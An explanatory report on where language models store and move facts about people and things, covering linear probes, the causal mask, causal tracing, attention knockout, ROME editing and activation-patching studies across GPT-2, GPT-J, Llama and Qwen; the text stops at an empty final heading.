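# Where language models encode facts about people and things, and how the choice of token affects what a probe finds

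## Activations, token positions and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model that learned the fact in training puts most of the probability on "German". Facts of this kind have three parts: a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, so the model has to supply the attribute. It does this by computing with long lists of numbers, which researchers can record and examine. They want to know at which points in the computation "German" becomes readable in those numbers, and whether it is readable because the model learned something about Merkel or only because "Merkel" sounds German.

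### From text to activations

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J). Common words usually get one token each, but names often take several. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). For simplicity, we treat each word of the Merkel prompt as a single token. The prompt then has seven token positions, with "Angela" at the fifth, "Merkel" at the sixth and "is" at the seventh.

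Every token starts out as a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied. Each layer has two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the vector:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a(i, ℓ) is what attention adds there, and m(i, ℓ) is what the MLP adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation.

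Each layer only adds to the activation, so an activation equals the token's embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added up to that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out this sum in full in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The embedding of the word "Merkel" therefore stays in the sum, along with whatever the model has added about the person, unless a later layer cancels it.

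The MLP applies the same function at every position, using only the vector at that position. Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over the positions it may draw on, then adds the weighted average of their transformed vectors to the position's own vector. After the top layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. For the model to answer "German", information favoring "German" has to reach the last position, which here is the token "is".

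Even a short prompt produces many activations to probe. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Seven tokens therefore give 224 activations, one per token at each layer, and "German" might be readable in only some of them.

### What the causal mask rules out

Models that write text from left to right use a causal mask in attention, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model sets the score of every forbidden connection to minus infinity before it converts scores into weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used the mask in the half of the network that produces text (the decoder) but not in the half that reads the input (the encoder). BERT, an older model that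 fills in blanks, uses an encoder, so in "Angela Merkel" the position of "Angela" can use information from "Merkel", which is impossible in GPT-style models.

The prompts "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and "The mother tongue of Angela Davis is" are identical up to and including "Angela", and later tokens cannot affect the activations at earlier ones. At each layer, the activation at "Angela" is therefore the same vector in both prompts, so no classifier can get "German" from it for the German chancellor and "English" for the American activist. A classifier can at best learn which language people named Angela tend to speak. It may still score above chance if most of the Angelas in the data are German, but that score would not show that the activation encodes anything about Merkel in particular.

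"Merkel" is the first token whose activation can hold facts about her. Geva and colleagues point out that the last subject token is the only position within a name that attends to the whole name, and their experiments find that facts do collect there. In the running example the relation comes before the name, so the activation at "Merkel" can also reflect that the question is about language. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes first, so the activation at "Merkel" is the same whether the text goes on to her mother tongue or her birthplace, and anything a probe reads there was encoded before the relation appeared. Only the final prompt token, "is", can draw on the whole input under either wording.

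So the mask excludes some positions from the search. To find out what the remaining ones contain, researchers need a measuring instrument.

### The linear probe

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. Say a researcher wants to know whether "mother tongue: German" is readable at the last subject token after layer 20. They collect a few thousand people whose mother tongue is on record, put each name into the prompt, run the model and save that one activation, h, per person. Then they fit

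P(German | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight vector w has as many entries as h. The product w · h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction h lies. For several languages at once there is one weight vector per language, and the probabilities are

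P(language k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Training fits the probabilities to the labels by adjusting w and b to minimize the average loss over everyone in the training set. For a person with label y (1 for German, 0 otherwise) and predicted probability p, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does for a probe that separates two classes of sentences at their last token. The language model's own weights stay fixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio (2016).

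Accuracy on the training data is nearly useless for judging a probe, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can fit any labeling of up to 4,097 points in general position, even a random one. The useful measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples not used in training. The data must also be split carefully. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which of nine sentences the researchers injected into a model's activations. In one of its experiments, all trials built on the same passage go into the same set, either training or test, so the probe can't gain accuracy by recognizing the passage. A probe trained on names could similarly gain accuracy by recognizing a surname that appears in both sets.

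The classifier is kept simple because a larger one could learn to work out the answer itself. A high score would then reflect the probe's ability rather than the contents of the activation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) traces this concern, that a large probe may "learn the task", to Hewitt and Liang. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this, but it still has some.

A probe's result holds only for the layer and token position from which the activations came. In *Slot Machines* (2026), researchers used a text that introduces up to eight entities in turn, each with a trait. They trained a separate linear classifier for each of 32 token positions and each entity mentioned so far. The current entity's trait was easy to read. The previous entity's trait was harder to read, and accuracy fell rapidly for earlier ones, except for the first entity, whose trait stayed readable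 throughout. Probing only one position would have given a quite different view of what the model tracks.

The choice of token also affects which layers a probe relies on most. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier that takes in all layers and learns how much weight to give each. At the last token of an entity's name, the weight peaks at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the first token of the model's answer, it peaks at layers 16, 19 and 21 in the three models. The paper suggests that the probe relies more on information about the word itself at the name position, and on more processed information at the answer position. It infers this from the depth of the layers and doesn't test it directly, but the explanation fits the way the residual stream builds up.

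The statement "the model encodes mother tongue" is incomplete without the token position that was probed. A low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the attribute may be encoded at another position or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### Four claims about one activation

Suppose the probe at "Merkel" does well on held-out people. One could then make four different claims, which discussions of probing often confuse.

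1. **Decodable:** a classifier can predict "German" from the activation.
2. **Recalled:** the model learned in training that this person's mother tongue is German, and the name brought the fact up.
3. **Guessed:** the model inferred "German" from a cue, such as the form of the name, without having the fact.
4. **Used:** the model's output depends on this information, so that changing it in the activation would change the answer.

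A probe's accuracy on held-out data shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but it does not establish anything else on the list. Barez and colleagues consider it proper to use a probe to show that information is present or to compare layers, but improper to conclude from the probe that the model relies on that information.

A model can give a correct answer by recalling a fact or by guessing. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have used the rule that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to be born in Sweden. They criticize earlier studies of fact recall for assuming that every correct prediction came from a recalled fact.

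A linear probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, though researchers commonly assume it does, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this assumption on very small models trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could predict how deeply nested the current position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth in the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced it by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. The probe's score therefore did not predict which intervention would damage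 the model. I would not conclude that the depth information was unused, because further interventions inside the attention computation suggested that the same directions help steer attention to the right bracket.

A wrong answer also does not show that the information is missing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model scores its two candidate answers 0 and Z − 2. The scores are then (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The first answer always wins, so the model is right only half the time, but the second score always reveals Z. Similarly, a model might answer "English" for some German speaker while "German" remains perfectly decodable from its activations.

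### Probe shortcut and name-based guess

A name that sounds German can raise a probe's score either because the model connects the name with the language or because the probe itself has learned that connection.

A probe can take a shortcut by learning an association that the model itself lacks. Suppose the training data contains many people called Schmidt, nearly all labeled "German". The activation at "Schmidt" still contains that token's embedding, so the probe only needs to learn that this vector goes with that label. The model need not associate Schmidt with Germany. The shortcut would work even on a model with random weights, where each token has its own arbitrary vector, provided that the test set includes other people called Schmidt. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same problem for grammar, where a probe for word class may succeed because it recognizes individual words.

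A probe can rely on such cues even when the fact itself can be read from the activations, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. In their example, activations have two dimensions, one for a person's gender and one for profession, and a probe is trained for gender. The gender dimension alone allows 100% accuracy, but the training objective they analyze also rewards a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the dividing line and the examples nearest to it. If profession also separates those nearest examples, tilting the line to take profession into account widens the margin, so the trained probe uses both dimensions. Logistic regression on cleanly separable data tends towards the same solution if training goes on long enough. By the same reasoning, a probe for the mother tongue a model recalls can also use the form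 of the person's name, even when it doesn't need to.

In a name-based guess, the model itself links the name to the answer, and no probe has to be involved. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT to fill in the native language of French-speaking actors. It gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. Geva and colleagues found what looks like the mechanism for such guesses in GPT-2. They translated the weights of individual attention heads into pairs of input and output tokens, which is an approximation because real heads work on activations, not bare tokens. One head in layer 31 linked "von" to "German" and "Sven" to "Swedish". A probe that picked up that head's output would be reading something the model had computed, but not a fact about a particular person.

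Angela Merkel is a poor test case for telling whether a probe's result comes from the name or from the fact, because both suggest "German". Ceccaldi is a better one because he is French but has an Italian-sounding surname. If a probe on his name returns "Italian", the result comes from the surname, and the model's own answer helps to show whether the model relied on the surname too. If the probe returns "French", the result cannot have come from the sound of the surname.

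## Facts gather at the last token of a name

Because of the causal mask, "Merkel" is the first position that can hold facts about Angela Merkel, but the model doesn't have to put any there. It could carry only the name forward and work out "German" at the final prompt token. Researchers test this by changing activations at chosen positions and measuring the effect on the answer. The first results, from 2022 and 2023, came mostly from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are tiny and outdated next to current models, so the layer numbers and percentages are only of historical interest. The main finding, that facts about a subject collect at the last token of its name, has largely held up in newer models, though the idea that each fact has a single place in the network has not.

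### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. It damages what the model knows about the subject, then tests which single activation can repair the answer. It is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from another run and see how the output changes. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle", it takes three runs:

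1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save every activation.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of all the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point normally.

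The indirect effect of the activation h(i, ℓ) is the probability it wins back:

IE(i, ℓ) = P(Seattle | noisy name, h(i, ℓ) restored) − P(Seattle | noisy name)

The method adds noise to the whole name but restores only one token, so it can compare the name's tokens with each other. The noise has to be strong, with a standard deviation about three times that of the embeddings, because weaker noise left the answer mostly intact, with little to restore.

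Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one activation at the last subject token, at layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. Activations at the final prompt token also had strong effects in the top layers, which was expected because the model's prediction is computed from them, but the effect at the last subject token was a new finding.

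The last subject token still stood out when the researchers also added noise to the token after the name, though the effects shrank somewhat. They ran this test because the last subject token had also been the last token with noise on it, which alone might have made it stand out.

A second worry is that a clean activation at the end of the name might hold only the identity of the Space Needle, with the model looking up "Seattle" somewhere else. Restoring it would still raise the probability of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues partially addressed this by restoring an activation at the last subject token while holding the outputs of the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. So the low-layer activations still need processing by the MLPs, and that processing is mostly complete by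 the higher layers. This is consistent with a lookup at the name itself, but it does not prove that the word "Seattle" is readable there.

They also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and add stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

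These are averages, and some names behave differently. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame", and the model seems to have guessed from the French title rather than recalled the fact. In another case no token of the name mattered much, and the model seems to have guessed "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt. Averaging only over statements that the model completes correctly does not exclude such guesses.

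### Blocking the path from the name

Causal tracing locates useful information in a model. Geva and colleagues studied when that information reaches the final prompt token, using a method they call attention knockout. They blocked attention from the final position to a chosen group of earlier positions, just as the causal mask blocks attention to future tokens. Information can still get through other layers if only one is blocked, so they blocked a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the network. They used about 1,200 correctly answered queries per model.

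Blocking the whole name in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject.

The 60% figure is somewhat inflated. GPT-style models depend on the first position in the input whatever token is there, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first position visible, the largest loss from blocking the name was 40%, though the two peaks stayed in the same order.

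The main experiment blocks all tokens of the name, so it can't show which one matters. In a follow-up on GPT-2, the final position could attend to only one token of the name. The probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when that was the first or second-to-last token, but the prediction was usually preserved when it was the last. Together with the restorations of single activations in causal tracing, this is the most direct early evidence that the last token in particular matters.

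### What the activation contains

To see what the activation at the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it came from the top layer and turned it into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 included "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35, they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

They turned this into a score, the attributes rate. For each subject s they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and word fragments, which left a set A(s) of more than 1,000 candidate words on average. If T is the set of the 50 most probable tokens according to the activation, then

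attributes rate = |T ∩ A(s)| / |T|

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. It stayed much lower at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the final prompt token.

The embeddings account for only part of these words, and the layers add most of what the score measures. In GPT-2, even the best-scoring token embedding within a name reached only 19.3% on average, and the mean of the name's embeddings reached 4.1%.

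But the score measures related words, which are not always facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A rate near 50% does not mean that the model has recalled half of the facts about a subject. Converting the contents of middle layers into vocabulary tokens is also approximate, and it works poorly in early layers.

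The attribute requested in the prompt was rarely near the top of the list. In cases where attention later extracted it, its average rank at the last subject token was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. A probe works better here than ranking vocabulary tokens, because it can learn the direction for one attribute separately from everything else the activation holds about the person.

### How the facts get there

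To find out which components put these words at the end of the name, Geva and colleagues zeroed the updates to only the last subject token, ten consecutive layers at a time. Removing the early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%.

Their account of recall has three steps. For the running example it goes like this:

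1. Early MLPs add many facts about Angela Merkel to the activation at "Merkel", most of which the prompt does not ask for.
2. Information about the relation, here "mother tongue", reaches the final prompt token "is".
3. Attention at "is" uses the relation to pick "German" out of the activation at "Merkel".

The third step, extraction, is a separate operation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token in at least one layer. When the researchers gave attention the name's early-layer activations instead of its later ones, that share fell by up to half, so extraction depends on the enrichment in step 1.

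Before MLPs can look up facts about a person, the model has to combine the parts of the name. "Adam" and "Smith" each belong to many people, and only the combination picks out the economist. Early attention layers combine the parts at the name's final token, a finding that *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) credits to 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues. Nanda's team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". After the early layers, a linear projection of the activation at "Jordan" was enough to recover the sport.

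They had hoped to explain the lookup neuron by neuron but could not. Several early MLP layers carried it out together, with later layers building on earlier ones, and no single layer or small group of neurons accounted for it. They concluded that one can treat the early layers as a large table that turns a name of several tokens into one vector of attributes. That is encouraging for probing, but it is an extrapolation from a task with three possible answers.

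### Varied training text puts facts at the name

Whether a model stores facts at the last token of a name depends on the training text, and nothing in the architecture requires it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this dependence in 2023 in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, so they knew every training sentence that contained each fact.

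When the training text contained only one biography of each person, the model could reproduce the text and still fail to answer questions about the person. Nearly linear probes found the person's attributes spread over other tokens of the biography and could not read them at the name. When the training text contained several versions of each biography, with reworded and reordered sentences, the probes could read the attributes at the name, and the model could learn to answer questions about them.

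The difference makes sense given what helps the model predict the next word. If the employer always follows the same sentence about the same university, the model can learn to predict the employer from the name and that sentence together, and never needs to link the employer to the name alone. When the sentences vary in order and wording, the name is the only dependable clue.

Real training text is varied for famous people and often repetitive for obscure ones, so a probe at the name might miss facts about an obscure person that the model could still produce in the right context. This problem may be less severe than it seems, because Allen-Zhu and Li also found that training on varied biographies of some people made facts about others easier to extract.

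### Tracing a fact and editing it

If facts enter at the last subject token through the MLPs, it should be possible to change a fact by changing an MLP there. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the MLP's internal vector at the last subject token, averaged over several texts that end in the name. The value v is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is

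W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. Multiplying out gives W′k = v, so the edited layer returns the new value whenever the old key comes up.

An MLP uses the same weights at every position, so the choice of token affects an edit only through the key. The researchers tried keys from different tokens and layers. Edits worked best when the key came from the last subject token at a middle layer. With keys from earlier or later tokens, the model failed to apply the new fact to rephrased prompts, wrongly applied it to other subjects, or both. This supports the last token using a different method from causal tracing.

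*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a fact is not easier to edit at the layers where causal tracing finds it. Successful edits are therefore weaker support for the traced layers than they had seemed. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed them easily.

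They then tried variants of the editing task that resemble causal tracing more closely. In the closest one, the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the name. Tracing effects did relate to editing success in that variant, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

This result is evidence against treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored. An edit only has to add a signal strong enough to override the old fact, which may stay where it was. The result has little bearing on token positions, however, because Hase and colleagues took the largest tracing effect over all tokens at each layer. Their comparison is between layers, so it does not change the evidence for the last subject token.

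### Newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts per model.

The early site at the last subject token appeared again across the model families, but the components that mattered there varied. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs mattered most, as before. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

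Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely on early attention more than on MLPs, but their tests give mixed evidence. When they held the most important attention layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in their corrupted state, the recovered probability fell by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. They attribute the small drop to information taking other routes around the blocked layers. However, when they set the attention updates at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers, related words disappeared from the model's top tokens. The evidence is therefore stronger for the position of the early site than for which component is responsible for it.

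The causal mask may not fully explain why facts gather at the last token of a name. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks anywhere in a text and usually let every token attend to every other, so facts could also gather at the first token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models and again finds an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late one at the answer position.

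Context before a name can change what the model encodes at the name's last token. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that depend on the year, such as who is chancellor of Germany. In four open-weight models, the year shifts the activation at the last subject token towards the fact that was true at that time. Information about the year also travels directly to the final position, and most queries use both routes.

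Hochman and colleagues present the strongest challenge to a simple picture. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts that each model answered correctly. They changed the activations of all the name's tokens together, so their results don't isolate the role of the last token. They first measured how many layers of processing the name needs. To do this, they copied the name's activations after a given layer into all higher layers, which stops further processing at those positions, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. This sufficient layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though some facts needed 15 layers or more.

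Next they tested which of the layers up to that point the model needs. To skip a layer, they replaced its activations at the name with those from a second prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still answered "German", it could do without that layer. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them. When they searched past the sufficient layer, they found, in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, a different set of layers that also produced the answer. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 14 for Llama and layer 18 for Qwen. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may never use these paths in an ordinary run. Still, the existence of these paths makes it hard to say that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

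The last test is the most relevant to reading a fact from one activation. Hochman and colleagues kept the name's activations from the sufficient layer, fed them to all higher layers, and replaced the name's activations below that layer with those from the other prompt. Llama then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56.05%. In those cases, the right answer apparently also depends on information that later tokens read from the name at lower layers.

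The failures might come from conflict between layers, since the lower ones now point to Bill Gates. A variant of the test removes that conflict by copying the sufficient activations into every layer. It still failed in 37% of cases for Llama and 62.65% for Qwen, although it also gives the lower layers inputs they would never normally receive.

"Sufficient" in this work means that the model needs no more processing at the name. The answer may not be explicit there yet, because the model can finish computing it at later tokens. A probe on "Merkel" at layer 5 of Llama may therefore find no trace of "German", even if the model easily recalls the fact.

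## How a fact reaches later tokens

Once the activation at "Merkel" holds facts about Angela Merkel, attention still has to carry "German" to the final prompt token, "is". Attention knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues suggested that information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. Newer experiments show more directly what the final token holds at each layer by copying activations from one prompt into another.

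### The relation arrives first

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, did this with four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and eight families of prompts. Two families cover countries' capitals and official languages, one covers chemical symbols, and five cover related words, such as plurals and opposites. Agarwal uses "entity" for what this report calls the subject.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Agarwal runs a second prompt, the donor, and saves the activation at its final token after a given layer. That activation then replaces the one at the same place in the France prompt, and the run continues normally. The answer depends on what the copied activation carries:

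| Donor prompt | Answer if it carries only the relation | Answer if it carries the donor's whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The official language of France is | French | French |
| The capital of Japan is | Paris | Tokyo |
| The official language of Japan is | French | Japanese |

Agarwal used the first donor to find the layer where the relation starts to control the final token, and the second to find the layer where the subject does. Agarwal counted control as starting at the first of two consecutive tested layers where the copy succeeded more than 40% of the time. The relation's control started at layer 10 in Llama-3-8B and layer 16 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the subject's at layers 20 and 32. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers, or 31% to 44% of the network's depth. With a 50% cutoff, it shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers. The relation still came first in every model at every cutoff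 from 20% to 50%.

With the first donor, "French" is the expected answer in both columns, so the two outcomes can't be told apart. The third donor avoids this problem. At the middle layer where the effect peaked, the models gave the answer corresponding to "French" in 79% to 86% of cases, so they applied the donor's relation to the subject of their own prompt. They gave the answer corresponding to "Japanese" in at most 11%. In late layers, the "Japanese" answer became the more common of the two. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a consistent 2024 result by Wang and colleagues, that relation information at the final token can be separated from subject information and moved to other prompts.

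The late-layer results are less informative about subjects. Near the top of the network, even activations copied from unrelated prompts replaced the answer, at a peak rate of 92% to 97% depending on the model. The activation at the final token is nearly the output itself by then, so copying it transfers an answer that the model has already computed.

### What the name holds in the meantime

The subject might begin to affect the output late because the model has no information about it until then. To test this, Agarwal copied activations between prompts with the same relation, such as from "The capital of Japan is" to "The capital of France is", either at the final token or from "Japan" to "France". In early and middle layers, copying the subject's activation changed the answer to the source prompt's answer, here "Tokyo", in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for the final token's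 activation. In late layers, copying the final token's activation did so in 88% to 97% of cases, compared with only 2% to 4% for the subject's. This switch occurred at about the layer where the subject began to affect the output in the first experiment.

Before the first layer, the activation at "Japan" is just the embedding of that word, so copying it amounts to editing the prompt. The model can still look up the capital afterwards. The early success rate of 90% to 100% therefore shows that the subject's identity is available at its own token, but not that "Tokyo" is already readable there.

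The late failure is more useful because it shows that the information the model uses from the subject has already reached the final token by then, so later changes at the subject's position hardly affect the answer. A probe on "Merkel" in the upper layers may still accurately decode "German" from an activation that no longer affects the answer.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar handover in a model that fills in blanks. Restoring clean activations at the subject repaired the answer through about layer 24. Between layers 25 and 28, the effect moved to the blank. In most layers, only one of the two positions had much effect.

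### Many partial answers add up

Geva and colleagues described attention at the final token as using the relation to pick out one attribute. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the process was less selective. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and found similar components in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

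Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. The model turns the last activation into a score for each word, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. This step is close to linear, so the score of "Italy" splits into one contribution from each attention head and each MLP. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens, so its contribution splits again. Leaving out a normalization step, the contribution that a head takes from token k to the score of word w is

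c(k, w) = α(k) · (h(k) W_V W_O) · u(w)

where α(k) is the attention weight from the final token to token k, h(k) is the activation at k that enters the layer, W_V and W_O are the head's weight matrices, and u(w) is the output vector for the word. This makes it possible to tell what a head takes from the name and what it takes from the relation.

Some heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, draw on the name more than ten times as much as on the relation. From "Colosseum" they extract "Italy" and "Rome". They extract such facts whatever the relation is, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of" a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, by about the same amounts for every subject. Mixed heads draw on both parts of the prompt, and the MLPs at the final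 token also raise the scores of many countries without favoring the right one. "Italy" gets the highest total because both the name and the relation raise its score.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with divisibility by 6. A model could memorize every multiple of 6. Or it could start a number's score at -1.5 and add 1 if the number is divisible by 2 and another 1 if it is divisible by 3. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither test alone identifies them.

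An additive process should leave traces of wrong answers at the final token, and it does. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranked first in the model's output, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, while "ancient" ranked 34th and "ruins" 98th. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's league, "NBA" ranked first and "Chicago Bulls" 40th. Unrequested attributes usually reach the final token with much less weight, though "Rome" is an exception because it is closely tied to the right answer.

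The relation still affects what the model takes from the name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* found that changing the relation changed which attention heads attended to the last subject token. The researchers took the 10% of heads whose attention to that token depended most on the relation and removed only the information those heads moved from it to the final token. The top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads of matched strength. The model therefore selects information by relation, but some information irrelevant to the relation also gets through.

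### What the relation contributes

Relation heads raise the scores of countries without information about the subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, go further and argue that the model gathers candidate answers at the last token of the relation and extracts the right one from them. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the name, in prompts such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of". In GPT-2 XL, restoring a component's output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average across layers, and no other position recovered more than 0.06. Llama-2 showed the same pattern, but the effect was only 0.06 points.

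They also measured the attributes rate at that token by counting matches with a list of 200 attributes that fit the relation. The rate rose until layer 36 of 48, and removing MLP updates lowered it much more than removing attention updates did.

The last relation token in these prompts is also the final prompt token, so any process that prepares the answer would show up there, whether the information came from the relation or from the name. Liu and colleagues report that the right answer was on the list of 200 for 68% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J, but these figures mostly reflect how complete the list was. The results are good evidence that the final token holds candidates of the right type, but weaker evidence that the model finds the answer by choosing among them.

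An activation can show clearly that a language should come next without showing which one. A probe trained on that activation could separate mother-tongue prompts from birthplace prompts, but not German speakers from French speakers.

The side effects of editing give some support to this division between the two positions. When Liu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it described Lionel Messi as a native speaker of Chinese, the edited model also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. ROME edits through the last subject token, which also appears in other questions about Messi. Over 10,000 edits, the model still favored the original answer on unrelated facts about the same subject in only 41.1% of cases. A method that edits through the last relation token raised this to 78.5%. But without an added constraint to protect other subjects, it preserved only 35.1%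 of facts with the same relation and a different subject, compared with 76.0% for ROME. A successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored, as Hase and colleagues showed, but the pattern of damage does indicate which prompts have similar activations at each position.

### Facts that depend on the year

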